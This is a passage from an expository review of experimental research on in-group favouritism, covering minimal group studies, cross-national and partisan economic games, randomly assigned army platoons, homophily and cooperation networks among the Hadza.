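| Inherited rule of helping those with a similar tag | Favouritism persists | Favouritism persists | Favouritism persists |

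## Experiments with groups created in the laboratory

People may favour compatriots because they share a language, have dealt with each other before or resent the same neighbours. To measure the effect of membership alone, experimenters create groups in the laboratory that have no such history.

### The minimal group procedure

In earlier research, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied boys at a holiday camp where the organisers set two groups against each other in contests that one side had to lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argue that groups can discriminate against each other without such open, official conflict, citing experiments that Tajfel and three colleagues published in 1971.

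Minimal groups are groups whose members share a trivial label and have no contact with each other. In one experiment, described by Hornsey (2008), participants estimated the number of dots on a page. The experimenters then labelled each person an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", supposedly because of the estimates but really at random. In another experiment, they grouped people by a supposed preference for paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky.

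Each participant then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other people by choosing one column from a table called an allocation matrix. Participants knew only each recipient's code number and group label. The example matrix below has the same form as the originals, but with five columns instead of thirteen.

| Recipient | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
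| Member of other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

Column A gives the participant's own group the most points and the largest lead. Column E produces the largest total, 32 points compared with 20 in column A, and column C treats the recipients equally. The experimenter later presents the same numbers with the recipients swapped, so the member of the other group gets the upper row. Column E now gives 25 points to the participant's own group and 7 to the other, which is best for both the participant's group and the total. Someone who cares only about the total chooses E both times, while someone who cares only about their own group moves from A to E. The number of columns the choice moves is called a "pull score" and measures how strongly one motive draws a person away from another.

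Another matrix separates wanting the group to have as much as possible from wanting it to have more than the other group. Its columns might run from 7 points for the participant's own group and 1 for the other to 19 for their own group and 25 for the other. A participant who chooses 7 and 1 gives up 12 points for their own group to put it 6 ahead. The psychologist Richard Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, lists three commonly used pull scores, which compare favouritism with the largest combined total, the largest lead with the largest gains, and favouritism with equality.

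Participants in minimal group experiments favoured their own group even when this reduced the total reward, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a teaching resource on research findings and their replication. Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory on this result. The finding is still open to Rabbie's objection that participants had a selfish reason to favour members of their own group.

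### What the pooled experiments show

Later experimenters mostly replaced the matrices with games in which helping someone means giving something up. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled the results in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a meta-analysis that covers 212 studies from 77 publications, according to *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* (Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues, 2015). Participants favoured their own group by 0.32 standard deviations overall, but this average includes real groups as well as groups created in the laboratory. They also expected more cooperation from their own group, by 0.41 standard deviations.

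Favouritism was much smaller in games without mutual dependence, such as the dictator game (d = 0.19), than in social dilemmas (d = 0.42). In the earlier example of gifts out of ten coins, these effects are gaps of about half a coin and one coin. The difference supports bounded generalized reciprocity, the theory that people help insiders because they expect insiders to help in return. The favouritism that remains in dictator games fits social identity theory better, because a dictator has nothing to gain from the recipient, although Yamagishi could attribute it to a default concern for reputation. This remaining favouritism does not fit Fischer's theory, which predicts none in a dictator game.

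This comparison is between different experiments, whose instructions, stakes and participants also differed. It therefore cannot establish that mutual dependence caused the whole difference.

Balliet and colleagues also found stronger favouritism when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. Reciprocity predicts this difference and social identity theory does not, as in the example of Anna and Ben.

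Favouritism was also stronger when players chose at the same time than when they chose in turn, which suggests that it depends partly on what players expect their partners to do. When players choose in turn, the second player can see what the first did and no longer needs the group label as a clue. The first player can hope that a generous move will bring a generous reply, even from an outsider.

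The lack of out-group derogation in the pooled results fits bounded generalized reciprocity and counts against any version of social identity theory in which people try to make outsiders worse off.

### Hiding the participant's group from the partner

In 1997, Jin and Yamagishi tested whether favouring insiders depends on what players know about each other's groups. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with an insider or an outsider. In the common-knowledge condition, both players knew each other's group. In the private-knowledge condition, the participant knew the partner's group, but the partner did not know the participant's. Participants cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders under common knowledge, but about equally often with both under private knowledge.

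The dictator game in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* included the same two conditions. The results supported Yamagishi's theory over Simpson's, which predicts favouritism even when the recipient does not know the dictator's group. Concern for reputation may therefore explain part of the favouritism in dictator games.

Yamagishi and Mifune suspected that earlier experimenters had missed a male tendency to form coalitions because their groups mixed men and women. They recruited 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University and ran separate sessions for men and women. Each student played six games, each with a different partner. In each game, students had 100 yen, then about one US dollar, and decided how much to give their partner. The experimenters doubled whatever they gave. Group membership was undisclosed in two games, common knowledge in two and private knowledge in two.

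Under common knowledge, men gave insiders about 14 yen more than they gave partners of unknown membership, and women gave them 10 yen more. Both men and women gave outsiders about as much as unknown partners, and both expected 12 or 13 yen more from insiders than from unknown partners. Under private knowledge, they no longer expected more from insiders, and women no longer favoured them. Men still gave more to insiders than to outsiders, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.46, compared with 0.68 under common knowledge).

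Yamagishi and Mifune interpret the men's behaviour as a way of signalling solidarity with their own group. Men who favoured their group more also reported a stronger desire to cooperate with it (a correlation of 0.33). The correlation with wanting to widen the gap between the groups was weaker and not statistically significant. People who gave more to insiders did not give less to outsiders, so there was no sign that helping one group meant spiting the other. The evidence that men and women differ is weaker, because it comes from separate tests for each sex rather than a direct comparison.

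In a later experiment, reported in *Test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015), 92 non-student participants again showed favouritism only under common knowledge. Those who were more afraid of being judged badly by others showed more favouritism, as a theory based on reputation would predict.

These experiments strongly support the belief explanation, but they do not rule out that people also care more about insiders. In 2009 the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li used a series of small games between members of laboratory groups to estimate how much weight participants put on a partner's earnings, both when they were ahead of the partner and when they were behind. With insiders, participants were more charitable when ahead and less envious when behind. They were also more willing to reward an insider's good behaviour,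 less willing to punish bad behaviour, and more likely to choose the option with the largest combined earnings when paired with one.

Distrust cannot explain how a participant responds to a move already made, as with the second player in the trust game, so treating insiders and outsiders differently suggests a difference in concern for them. But a player who follows Yamagishi's default would also treat insiders generously here, to protect a reputation. The estimated weights summarise behaviour, and we cannot tell from them alone whether affection or habit produced it.

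### Favouritism over repeated rounds

If people favour insiders because they expect them to be more generous, they should stop once they find that insiders are no more generous than outsiders. Dorrough and colleagues looked for this change in two experiments with 72 and 96 people, mostly students in Bonn and Erfurt, Germany. The groups were real universities rather than minimal groups, but the experimenters controlled every meeting between their members.

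At the start, the two laboratories held a short video call so that participants could see that the other group existed. Participants then played ten rounds with people from their own university and ten with people from the other, with a different partner each round. Which group came first varied between sessions. In each round, both players had 10 Taler, worth 5 cents each, and chose how many to give to their partner. The experimenters doubled the amount given. Players predicted their partner's gift beforehand and learned the actual amount afterwards.

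Over all rounds, participants gave insiders 0.70 Taler more than outsiders in the first experiment and 1.01 more in the second. They showed no clear favouritism in the first round, when the gap across both experiments was 0.05 Taler. The margin of error was about one Taler either way, though, so a gap of average size could have gone undetected. By the last round, the gap was 1.65 Taler.

Experience did not gradually widen the gap. Participants raised or lowered their expectations by similar amounts after a pleasant or unpleasant surprise, whichever group the partner came from. In the first experiment, the gap jumped when participants changed groups, from 1.25 Taler in favour of outsiders in round 10 to 2.35 in favour of insiders in round 11. Dorrough and colleagues suggest that people start to favour insiders once they have both groups in mind and can compare them. In the second experiment,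 the jump was smaller and not statistically significant.

The jump may also come from chance differences in generosity between sessions. In the first experiment, participants who met outsiders first gave about 1.5 Taler more overall than those who met insiders first. If the sessions that began with outsiders contained more generous people, outsiders would look favoured in the first half and insiders in the second. A steady favouritism of 0.7 Taler towards insiders would then appear as a gap of about −0.8 before the change and 2.2 after it, close to the observed gaps. With only three sessions in the first experiment and four in the second, such chance differences are likely enough to matter.

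### Cooperation that harms the other group

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of whether people want to harm others, so Aaldering, Ten Velden, De Dreu and colleagues designed a game with two versions for *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (2018). Helping insiders directly hurts outsiders in one version but not in the other. Participants could keep each unit of money, invest it in their own group or invest it in a pool for both groups. The table gives the return in euros on one unit.

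| Use of one unit | The participant | Each other member of own group | Each member of other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invest in own group, harmless version | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Invest in own group, harmful version | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Invest in both groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Participants always earn the most by keeping their money. Investing in their own group has the same effect on that group in both versions, but in the harmful version it also puts the group further ahead of its rival. People who want their group to come out ahead should therefore invest more in it when doing so hurts outsiders. Aaldering and colleagues derive this prediction from social identity theory and from theories in which warfare between groups shaped human cooperation. Bounded generalized reciprocity gives no reason to expect people to invest more when it hurts outsiders.

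In three experiments, Aaldering and colleagues found that participants preferred investing in their own group to investing in both, but found no evidence that participants wanted to widen the gap between the groups. Prosocial people, who generally like divisions that are good for both sides, invested in their own group as long as this did not harm the other. More individualistic people did so whether or not it caused harm. Participants still favored their own group in the third experiment, where investing in both groups would have produced the greater total benefit.

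The first experiment had only 101 usable participants and about a 69 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size that Balliet and colleagues had found in social dilemmas, so finding no difference in one such experiment would mean little. The evidence against a taste for harm is stronger because prosocial participants held back from harming outsiders, the opposite of what that taste would produce.

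Researchers disagree about whether people become more parochial when they are mentally taxed. De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (*In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, 2015) concluded that mentally taxed people are especially likely to show parochial altruism, or self-sacrifice for their own side in a conflict. Aaldering and colleagues mentally taxed participants in two of their three experiments and found that it made no difference.

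A newer game, from *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, lets researchers measure three preferences separately: universalism, weak parochialism and strong parochialism.

### Favouritism when cooperation is already the best outcome

Imagawa et al. recruited 300 people online in Japan for a stag hunt experiment and analysed the decisions of 287. They asked participants to choose between paintings, then told all of them that they belonged to the Klee group. If both players cooperated, each got 200 yen. A player who did not cooperate got 100 yen whatever the partner did, and one who cooperated alone got nothing. Cooperating therefore paid better on average if the partner was more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

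Each participant played once with an insider, once with an outsider and once with someone whose group the experimenters did not disclose.

| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Undisclosed | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

In Imagawa et al.'s experiment, participants who expected more cooperation from insiders than from outsiders were much more likely to favour insiders in their own choices. A separate measure of how much they valued each partner's earnings did not predict favouritism. Both results support the belief explanation. But participants gave their predictions after making their choices, so some may have given predictions that justified what they had already done.

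Of the 12-point gap between insiders and outsiders, 7 points came from extra cooperation with insiders and 5 from reduced cooperation with outsiders. Such a reduction is unusual. In *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, for example, experimenters labelled people only with the letters A and B. Most participants (57 of the 79 As and 70 of the 87 Bs) gave outsiders and unattached people the same amount. Imagawa et al. acknowledge that their own result may have arisen by chance and call for the experiment to be repeated in a more controlled setting.

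### Sameness without groups

In the minimal group procedure, a person in the Klee group who gives to another member is helping both a fellow group member and someone who apparently made the same choice. Ramsey points out that the procedure always varies these two things together, so experimenters cannot tell which one matters. Tajfel and his colleagues had considered this problem, and in 1973 Billig and Tajfel argued that simply putting the word "group" into the instructions radically changed how participants saw the situation.

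In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey (2024) ran seven experiments with more than 1,400 people living in the United Kingdom. Participants estimated a number of dots, chose between a Klee and a Kandinsky, or tossed a coin. The experimenters then told them one other person's estimate, choice or toss and asked them to allocate money, without dividing anyone into groups or mentioning group membership.

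In the first experiments, participants used matrices like Tajfel's and favoured people with the same coin-toss outcome, much as members of minimal groups favour insiders. In one comparison, 238 people did the coin toss without groups and 238 did it with the classic division into groups. Ramsey describes the results as qualitatively similar, though the groups may still have had some effect.

In later, simpler experiments, participants went through repeated trials in which another person's judgement or coin toss either matched theirs or did not, and after each trial they assigned money to that person. They gave 43.1 per cent more on matching trials. Deschrijver and Ramsey call the factor behind this "sheer difference". Ramsey suggests that the brain treats a mismatch between two people as mildly unpleasant, like other conflicting information.

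If this is right, part of the favouritism that researchers have attributed to group membership since 1971 is a response to similarity between two individuals. To measure the effect of membership, experimenters would have to vary membership and similarity separately, for example by pairing members of the same group who made different choices. Deschrijver and Ramsey do not claim that groups are unimportant. Participants may also have come to see people who like Klee as a group, even though nobody had named one.

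The coin-toss result goes against theories that treat similarity as information, such as Fischer's, because people learn nothing about each other from a matching toss. An inherited habit of helping anyone who shares a visible mark would fit the result better.

### Stakes, partners and guessing the purpose

In the matrix tasks and in Deschrijver and Ramsey's experiments, participants divided money that they could not keep, so their choices show which recipients they preferred but not whether they would give up their own money to favor them. When participants did give up their own money, the sums were small. Yamagishi and Mifune's students risked 100 yen in each game, and the bonus in the stag hunt experiment was at most 200 yen. People might not favor their own group in the same way if a month's wages were at stake.

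Many participants also had no real partner. Imagawa et al. told participants that they were playing with others in real time, but matched nobody during the experiment and worked out the bonuses afterwards. Of the seven earlier studies of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that Dorrough and colleagues reviewed, four used fake partners. This matters less for a single choice, provided that participants believe the partner is real, but it matters a great deal over many rounds, because the experimenter decides how generous each group will be. Such designs cannot show whether real members of the same group would come to treat each other better.

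Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of several famous social psychology experiments, applies this objection to the minimal group procedure. Tajfel's participants could not consider merit, need or past favours, as people normally do when they share things out. They had almost no information except the group label, and the matrices drew attention to it. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments since 1970 to find what strengthens discrimination. They found the strongest evidence for priming norms, which means bringing a standard of conduct to mind beforehand. This is compatible with participants trying to work out what behaviour the situation calls for.

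A wish to please the experimenter does not easily explain the experiments on private knowledge. The partner's label was just as noticeable there, so participants who wanted to please should still have favoured their own group, yet in most of those experiments favouritism disappeared. The explanation is more plausible for Deschrijver and Ramsey's repeated trials, in which a match or mismatch came immediately before every request to assign money.

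## Experiments with nations, political parties and army units

Minimal groups have no past, so experiments with them give little evidence of how much people favour the groups that matter in their lives. To measure that, experimenters recruit people who already belong to a nation or party and tell them the nation or party of an otherwise anonymous partner.

### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 nations

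In December 2018, Romano and colleagues ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with 18,411 people in 42 nations that hold about 73 per cent of the world's population. They recruited from online panels and stratified the samples by age, gender and income. Each participant made twelve decisions, four with compatriots, four with foreigners and four with people of unstated nationality, without learning what any partner had done.

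Participants in all 42 nations gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, and the gap was statistically significant in 39. It averaged 0.22 standard deviations and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with 29 nations between 0.14 and 0.31. Most samples had about 400 people, so chance alone would produce some of this spread.

Romano and colleagues found that the gap was not predicted by a nation's rule of law, government effectiveness, religiosity, past disease or ease of forming new relationships. Many theorists had expected the gap to vary more between nations. Some argued that people rely less on their own group where courts and officials protect them in dealings with strangers, and others that a history of infectious disease makes people wary of outsiders. Nations did differ in how generous people were to everyone. Participants gave away an average of 34 per cent of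 their units in Japan and 49 per cent in Bolivia, and they tended to give more in nations that had little infectious disease in the past and where new relationships were easier to form.

In most nations the money was imaginary. To check whether this mattered, the experimenters paid some randomly chosen participants in Brazil, India and Poland for one of their decisions. Real money did not change overall generosity or the gap.

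These results come from people who join online panels. In Pakistan, three quarters of the participants were men, and the average age was 29. Earlier research in less industrialised societies had found that favouritism varies more from place to place. Romano and colleagues suggest that the participants or the games may explain the difference, because dividing money between an insider and an outsider is a different choice from dividing it between oneself and one partner. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, conclude that favouritism is not universal and depends on local circumstances, including whether people see the groups as unequal in status or unfairly treated.

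### Does reputation explain the gap?

Bounded generalized reciprocity holds that people favour members of their own group to protect their reputation. If so, favouritism should appear mainly when others can see what they do. Romano and colleagues told participants that half of their decisions would be published on a website, under a nickname, and the other half kept private. Participants favoured compatriots about as much in both halves. Publication made them slightly more generous to compatriots, foreigners and strangers alike.

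This counts against the reputation account, though the publicity was weak. The nickname was two letters and two numbers, so nobody could connect it to a person. In a pilot with 369 people, the prospect of publication raised the average gift only from 4.27 to 4.62 units out of ten. A defender of the theory could also say that participants followed their default even when their choices were private. The experimenters varied who could see the choice, but not whether the partner knew the participant's nationality. Yet in Yamagishi's experiments, hiding the participant's group from the partner usually made favouritism disappear.

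Romano, Balliet, Yamagishi and Liu had already varied reputation in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), an experiment with more than 3,000 people. Participants played both roles in the trust game with compatriots, foreigners and people of unknown nationality, and in some games their reputation was at stake. They trusted compatriots more and cooperated with them more. In all the societies, people trusted and cooperated more when their reputation was at stake. As in the 42 nations, religiosity and disease did not predict how strongly a society favoured its own members, and neither did material security.

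*Unbounded indirect reciprocity* (2017) suggests that reputation might matter across group boundaries because a good reputation with outsiders benefits anyone who will meet members of that group again. In five experiments with 2,814 people in total, participants cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake.

Together, these experiments weaken the reputation part of Yamagishi's theory more than the part about expectations. If reputation makes people more cooperative with everyone, it does not explain well why they cooperate more with insiders. In the 42 nations, participants expected compatriots to give more than other partners would, and those expectations correlated with favouritism. The experiments on private knowledge also fit the expectations explanation.

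The psychologist Carsten De Dreu interprets the 17-society results differently in *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations*. He points out that participants trusted compatriots about as much as foreigners, or slightly more, and trusted both more than people of unknown nationality. He suggests that people withhold trust from a partner they know nothing about because they feel unable to judge them, and that any detail about the partner helps, even one that gives no evidence of trustworthiness.

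If he is right, the choice of comparison matters. Suppose participants trust 60 per cent of compatriots, 58 per cent of foreigners and 48 per cent of strangers whose nationality is not given. Comparing compatriots with everyone else, as the experimenters did, gives a gap of 7 points, although compatriots and foreigners differ by only 2. Romano and colleagues used the same comparison in the 42 nations, so their figure of 0.22 depends partly on how people treat partners of unstated nationality.

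### People who favour compatriots less

Favouritism varied far more between individuals than between nations. Men and people with less education favoured compatriots more in the 42 nations, but these effects were so small that only a very large sample could reveal them. Men also showed more favouritism than women in the 17 societies.

*Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2024) relates the choices of 3,236 people in 17 societies to their attitudes. People who identified more strongly with their nation favoured compatriots more in the trust game. Social identity theory predicts this, but many experiments with social dilemmas have failed to find it. People who regarded their national institutions as trustworthy and benevolent also showed more favouritism, which contradicts the idea that secure people need their own group less. These are correlations, so they could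 also arise if people who expect good treatment from compatriots come to identify with the nation and trust its institutions.

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, looked for people who are less attached to national boundaries. They define global consciousness as an awareness of how connected and how different human beings are, and a will to act morally on humanity's behalf. They measured it with three questionnaires and sorted about 11,000 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States into low, medium and high profiles. In one of their Prisoner's Dilemmas, with nearly 5,000 people, participants gave away the following average shares of the money.

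| Global consciousness | To a compatriot | To a foreigner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points |
| Medium | 53.0% | 48.3% | 4.7 points |
| High | 58.7% | 56.0% | 2.6 points |

People with a high profile were more generous to compatriots and much more generous to foreigners, so their gap was smaller. But the profiles accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the gap. People who describe themselves as caring about all humanity may also want their choices to match their answers. To reduce that problem, Liu and colleagues had 1,449 people play the game about three months after completing the questionnaires. People with the high profile again had a smaller gap than those with the low one, 2.2 points compared with 5.3, but people with different profiles no longer differed in how much they gave to compatriots or to foreigners.

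### Supporters of rival parties

Supporters of rival parties share a country and usually a language, but their interests openly conflict. *Political Ideology, Trust, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Tybur and colleagues, 2018) reports on 362 Americans studied before the 2012 presidential election and 366 studied after it. Both Republicans and Democrats cooperated more with a partner from their own party. Their expectations explained the difference, since each side expected its own supporters to cooperate more. Liberals showed slightly more concern than conservatives for how a partner fared, but ideology did not predict how much people cooperated in general.

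Expectations cannot explain everything that partisans do to each other. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,842 people in the weeks before the 2024 election. In the trust game, a sender could keep $2.50 or pass it on. If the sender passed it on, the receiver chose between $3.75 for each player and $11 for themselves. In a new "nastiness game", the receiver got $2.50 whatever happened and decided only whether the sender got $3.75 or nothing. The receiver had no money to gain or lose, so leaving the sender with nothing could only hurt the sender. One in ten participants received real money for one of their decisions.

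| Choice | Partner from own party | Partner from rival party |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sender passes on the money | 63.3% | 44.5% |
| Trust game: receiver keeps all $11 | 33.5% | 53.5% |
| Nastiness game: sender passes on the money | 74.1% | 47.2% |
| Nastiness game: receiver leaves the sender nothing | 8.1% | 34.0% |

Participants correctly expected worse treatment from opponents than from their own side, but they overestimated how bad it would be. In the trust game, they expected 25 per cent of opponents to share the money, and 46.5 per cent did. They also underestimated their own side, expecting 49 per cent to share when 66.5 per cent did.

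Many of those who left an opponent with nothing thought it was the right thing to do. In the nastiness game, 46 per cent of them chose the "give nothing" end of the scale when asked how they should decide. In the last experiment, half of the participants first watched a film in which people with opposing views build a bar counter together and then talk over a beer. The film made participants like opponents slightly more and reduced the share of receivers who left an opponent with nothing from 28.5 to 21.9 per cent, but it did not make senders significantly more trusting.

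Fetchenhauer and colleagues also had every participant play with a partner whose politics were not disclosed. In all eight comparisons from the first two experiments, participants treated opponents significantly worse than this partner. They treated their own side significantly better than this partner in only three, all of which concerned whether to pass on the money. This pattern is out-group derogation, whereas studies of nations and minimal groups usually find in-group favoritism.

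The order of play makes this conclusion less secure. Participants always played with the stranger first, before the experimenters mentioned politics. If people grow less generous from game to game, they would treat the stranger better just for coming first, which would exaggerate derogation and hide favouritism. Such a decline could not explain the gap between the two parties, because their order was random. Earlier trust games with American partisans found discrimination by senders but not by receivers, so hostility may have grown, or the 2024 design may have brought out more of it.

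### What a real label carries with it

A participant who learns that a partner is a conservative, a Venezuelan or a Black American also draws conclusions, right or wrong, about how that person is likely to behave, how well off they are and how others treat them. Any of these conclusions can change how much the participant cooperates, whether or not the two players are alike.

*Effects of race and political identity on interpersonal cooperation* (Willcox, Imada and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment from September 2020 with 459 Americans. Each participant had 50 cents in a Prisoner's Dilemma and met four partners, one for each combination of Black or White and liberal or conservative. White liberals gave more to Black partners (32.6 cents) than to White partners (30.7 cents), as did Black liberals (27.7 cents compared with 24.2).

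The method used earlier for nurses and teachers separates the effect of a partner's race from the effect of sharing it. On average, liberals gave Black partners 2.7 cents more than White partners, whatever the giver's race, and sharing a race added only 0.7 cents. An experiment with only Black liberals would have shown a clear preference for partners of their own race, most of which was due to the partner's race alone. White conservatives slightly favoured White partners. The sample contained only 48 Black conservatives, and their preferences were too small to distinguish from chance.

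Shared politics mattered much more than shared race. White liberals gave 37.4 cents to liberals and 25.9 to conservatives, while White conservatives gave 35.8 cents to conservatives and 31.4 to liberals. By the same method, sharing a political outlook with the partner added 7.9 cents to what White participants gave, and having a liberal partner added 3.5 cents.

*Political partisanship and perceived partisan threat relate to simple trust decisions* also contains a possible partner effect. Participants of average ideology for the sample entrusted Republican partners with about a third of a standard deviation less money than Democratic ones. This gap is a partner effect if those participants favoured neither party, but some of it is ordinary favouritism if they leaned towards the Democrats.

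In *Cross-national in-group favoritism in prosocial behavior*, Fiedler, Hellmann and colleagues (2018) had 915 people in Chile, Peru, Colombia, Venezuela and the United States divide 100 points, worth about a dollar, with a compatriot and with three foreigners. Participants gave compatriots 11.68 points more on average. Latin Americans mostly split the money equally with compatriots but not with foreigners, whereas participants from the United States mostly split it equally with both. Status and wealth may have affected these results, because the foreigners paired with the 99 participants from the United States were all Latin American. If the participants thought of those partners as poorer, a wish to help them could have cancelled out a preference for compatriots.

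Fiedler and colleagues also measured how close participants felt to national groups. Participants chose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle standing for themselves and the other for a national group. Those who felt further from a foreign nation favoured their own more strongly. Favouritism varied with the game as well as the nation. Peruvians clearly favoured compatriots when dividing money, yet Peru had the smallest gap of the 42 nations in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

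### Platoons formed at random

In all these experiments, the experimenters could randomly assign participants' partners but not their groups. People who join a party or a student fraternity already differ from people who do not, and two nations differ in wealth, language and customs. Any of these differences may therefore cause a gap in cooperation. To isolate the effect of belonging to a real group, a researcher needs groups whose members share daily life but were assigned at random.

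Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, studied new Swiss Army officers on a four-week course. The army assigned them to platoons at random, keeping the mix of service branches the same in each, and the trainees knew that nobody had chosen a platoon. Platoons did not compete with each other. Their members spent nearly the whole working day together and, within three weeks, more of their free time too, although four in five knew people in other platoons.

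In the third week, 116 officers played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each either kept 20 points or passed them all to a partner, who received double. The experimenters told half of the officers that their partner came from their own platoon and told the other half that he came from a different one. The players did not know who their partners were, and they learned the results by post after the course had ended and the platoons had dispersed.

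Among officers paired with a member of their own platoon, 69 per cent cooperated, compared with 50 per cent of those paired with someone from another platoon. The platoons had been formed at random, so officers had no reason to think that those in other platoons were richer, less honest or more hostile. The 19-point gap must therefore come from belonging to the same platoon, including the three weeks spent together.

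Officers also expected more of their own platoon to cooperate (57 per cent) than of another platoon (41 per cent). Once Goette and colleagues took those expectations into account, being in the same platoon no longer predicted cooperation. However, as in the Japanese stag hunt, the experimenters asked for predictions only after the officers had chosen.

Another 112 officers watched a Prisoner's Dilemma as third parties and could spend points to fine a player. They fined members of other platoons no more than members of their own, so there was no sign of hostility towards outsiders. However, they fined a defector more when his victim came from their own platoon.

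The platoon results could not separate the effects of shared membership and shared experience. To separate them, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, repeated the games with 230 other trainees from the same course, grouped by the last digit of their social security number. Cooperation was about 10 points higher within these minimal groups than between them, half the gap for platoons. Trainees cooperated equally with outsiders in both cases, which suggests that time spent together made officers more cooperative with insiders without making them less cooperative with anyone else. But neither the difference between the two gaps nor the smaller gap itself was statistically significant.

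Punishment differed more clearly between the two kinds of group. Officers in the number groups fined defectors from their own group less than defectors from another group, whichever group the victim belonged to. Officers in the platoons fined defectors from either group equally, but fined them more when the victim was from their own platoon. Experiments with minimal groups can therefore mislead about the form of favouritism as well as its size.

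### Real groups and minimal groups compared

The table converts percentages into Cohen's d. For the 42 nations, it uses the figure Romano and colleagues calculated from the amounts people gave.

| Groups | Choice | Own group | Other group | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting preference, the Japanese stag hunt described earlier | Cooperating | 78% | 66% | 0.27 |
| Last digit of a number, Goette and colleagues | Cooperating | about 60% | 50% | 0.2 |
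| Platoons, Goette and colleagues | Cooperating | 69% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 42 nations, Romano and colleagues | Amount given | – | – | 0.22 |
| US parties, Fetchenhauer and colleagues | Passing on the money in the trust game | 63% | 45% | 0.38 |
| US parties, Fetchenhauer and colleagues | Leaving the sender $3.75 in the nastiness game | 92% | 66% | 0.67 |

Real groups do not reliably produce more favouritism than arbitrary ones. Sharing a nationality had about the same effect as sharing a digit. Sharing a platoon or a political party had a larger effect. The platoon members spent their days together, and the party members were in the middle of an election campaign.

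The figure for nations compares compatriots with foreigners and strangers combined, while the other rows compare insiders with outsiders alone. This difference matters most for the parties. Receivers in the nastiness game did not treat their own side significantly better than partners whose politics were undisclosed, so nearly all of the 0.67 reflects worse treatment of opponents.

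## Who people choose as partners outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own partners from those they happen to meet, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose the partner.

### Preference and opportunity

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of research on marriage, friendship, work, advice and other ties. In every kind of tie, similar people had contact with each other more often than dissimilar people did. Race and ethnicity divided Americans most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. One national survey asked adults with whom they discussed important matters. Of those who named at least two people, only 8 per cent named anyone of another race.

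Some of this similarity arises without any preference. If a town is 80 per cent Catholic and 20 per cent Protestant, and everyone makes friends at random, about four in five of a Catholic's friends will be Catholic. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily. If the town's Protestants instead find 60 per cent of their friends among fellow Protestants, the 40 points above the 20 per cent expected by chance are inbreeding homophily. Nearly all the homophily in American Jews' marriages was of this second kind, since Jews made up less than 2 per cent of the population but about 80 per cent of their marriages were to other Jews.

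Inbreeding homophily is not a measure of preference either, because it includes the effects of neighbourhoods, schools, workplaces and clubs, which bring similar people together before anyone chooses a friend. The average man's membership of a voluntary association put him in contact with 37 other members, of whom 8 were women. The average woman's put her in contact with 29, of whom 4 were men. If a man made friends at his club without regard to sex, about four in five of those friends would be men.

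People can have contact without treating each other kindly. McPherson and colleagues point out that crime, like friendship, tends to occur within racial groups, because offenders also tend to encounter people of their own race. Researchers therefore have to measure both ties and behaviour to learn whether people who cooperate seek each other out.

### Cooperation among the Hadza

The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, and a few hundred of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30 people that move every month or two, and anyone can leave for another camp. In *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues mapped the ties among 205 adults in 17 camps.

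The researchers recorded ties in two ways. They showed people photographs of 517 Hadza adults, asked whom they would like to live with after the current camp ended, and counted only same-sex choices. They also gave each person three sticks of honey to pass on anonymously to others in the camp. The first method produced 1,263 ties and the second 426.

They measured cooperation with a public goods game, also played with honey. Each adult received four sticks and decided in private how many to put into a box. The researchers added three sticks for every one donated, then divided the contents equally among the camp's players. In a camp with twelve players, each donated stick returned a third of a stick to its donor. On average, people gave slightly more than half of their honey.

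Generous people tended to live near other generous people. To see how much clustering chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the donations among all the participants 1,000 times. The real camps differed from one another more than the shuffled ones did, and people within a camp differed less. People also tended to have ties to others who gave similar amounts. For each extra stick a person donated, each of the campmates they had chosen donated an extra 0.13 sticks on average, and each person to whom they had given honey donated an extra 0.21.

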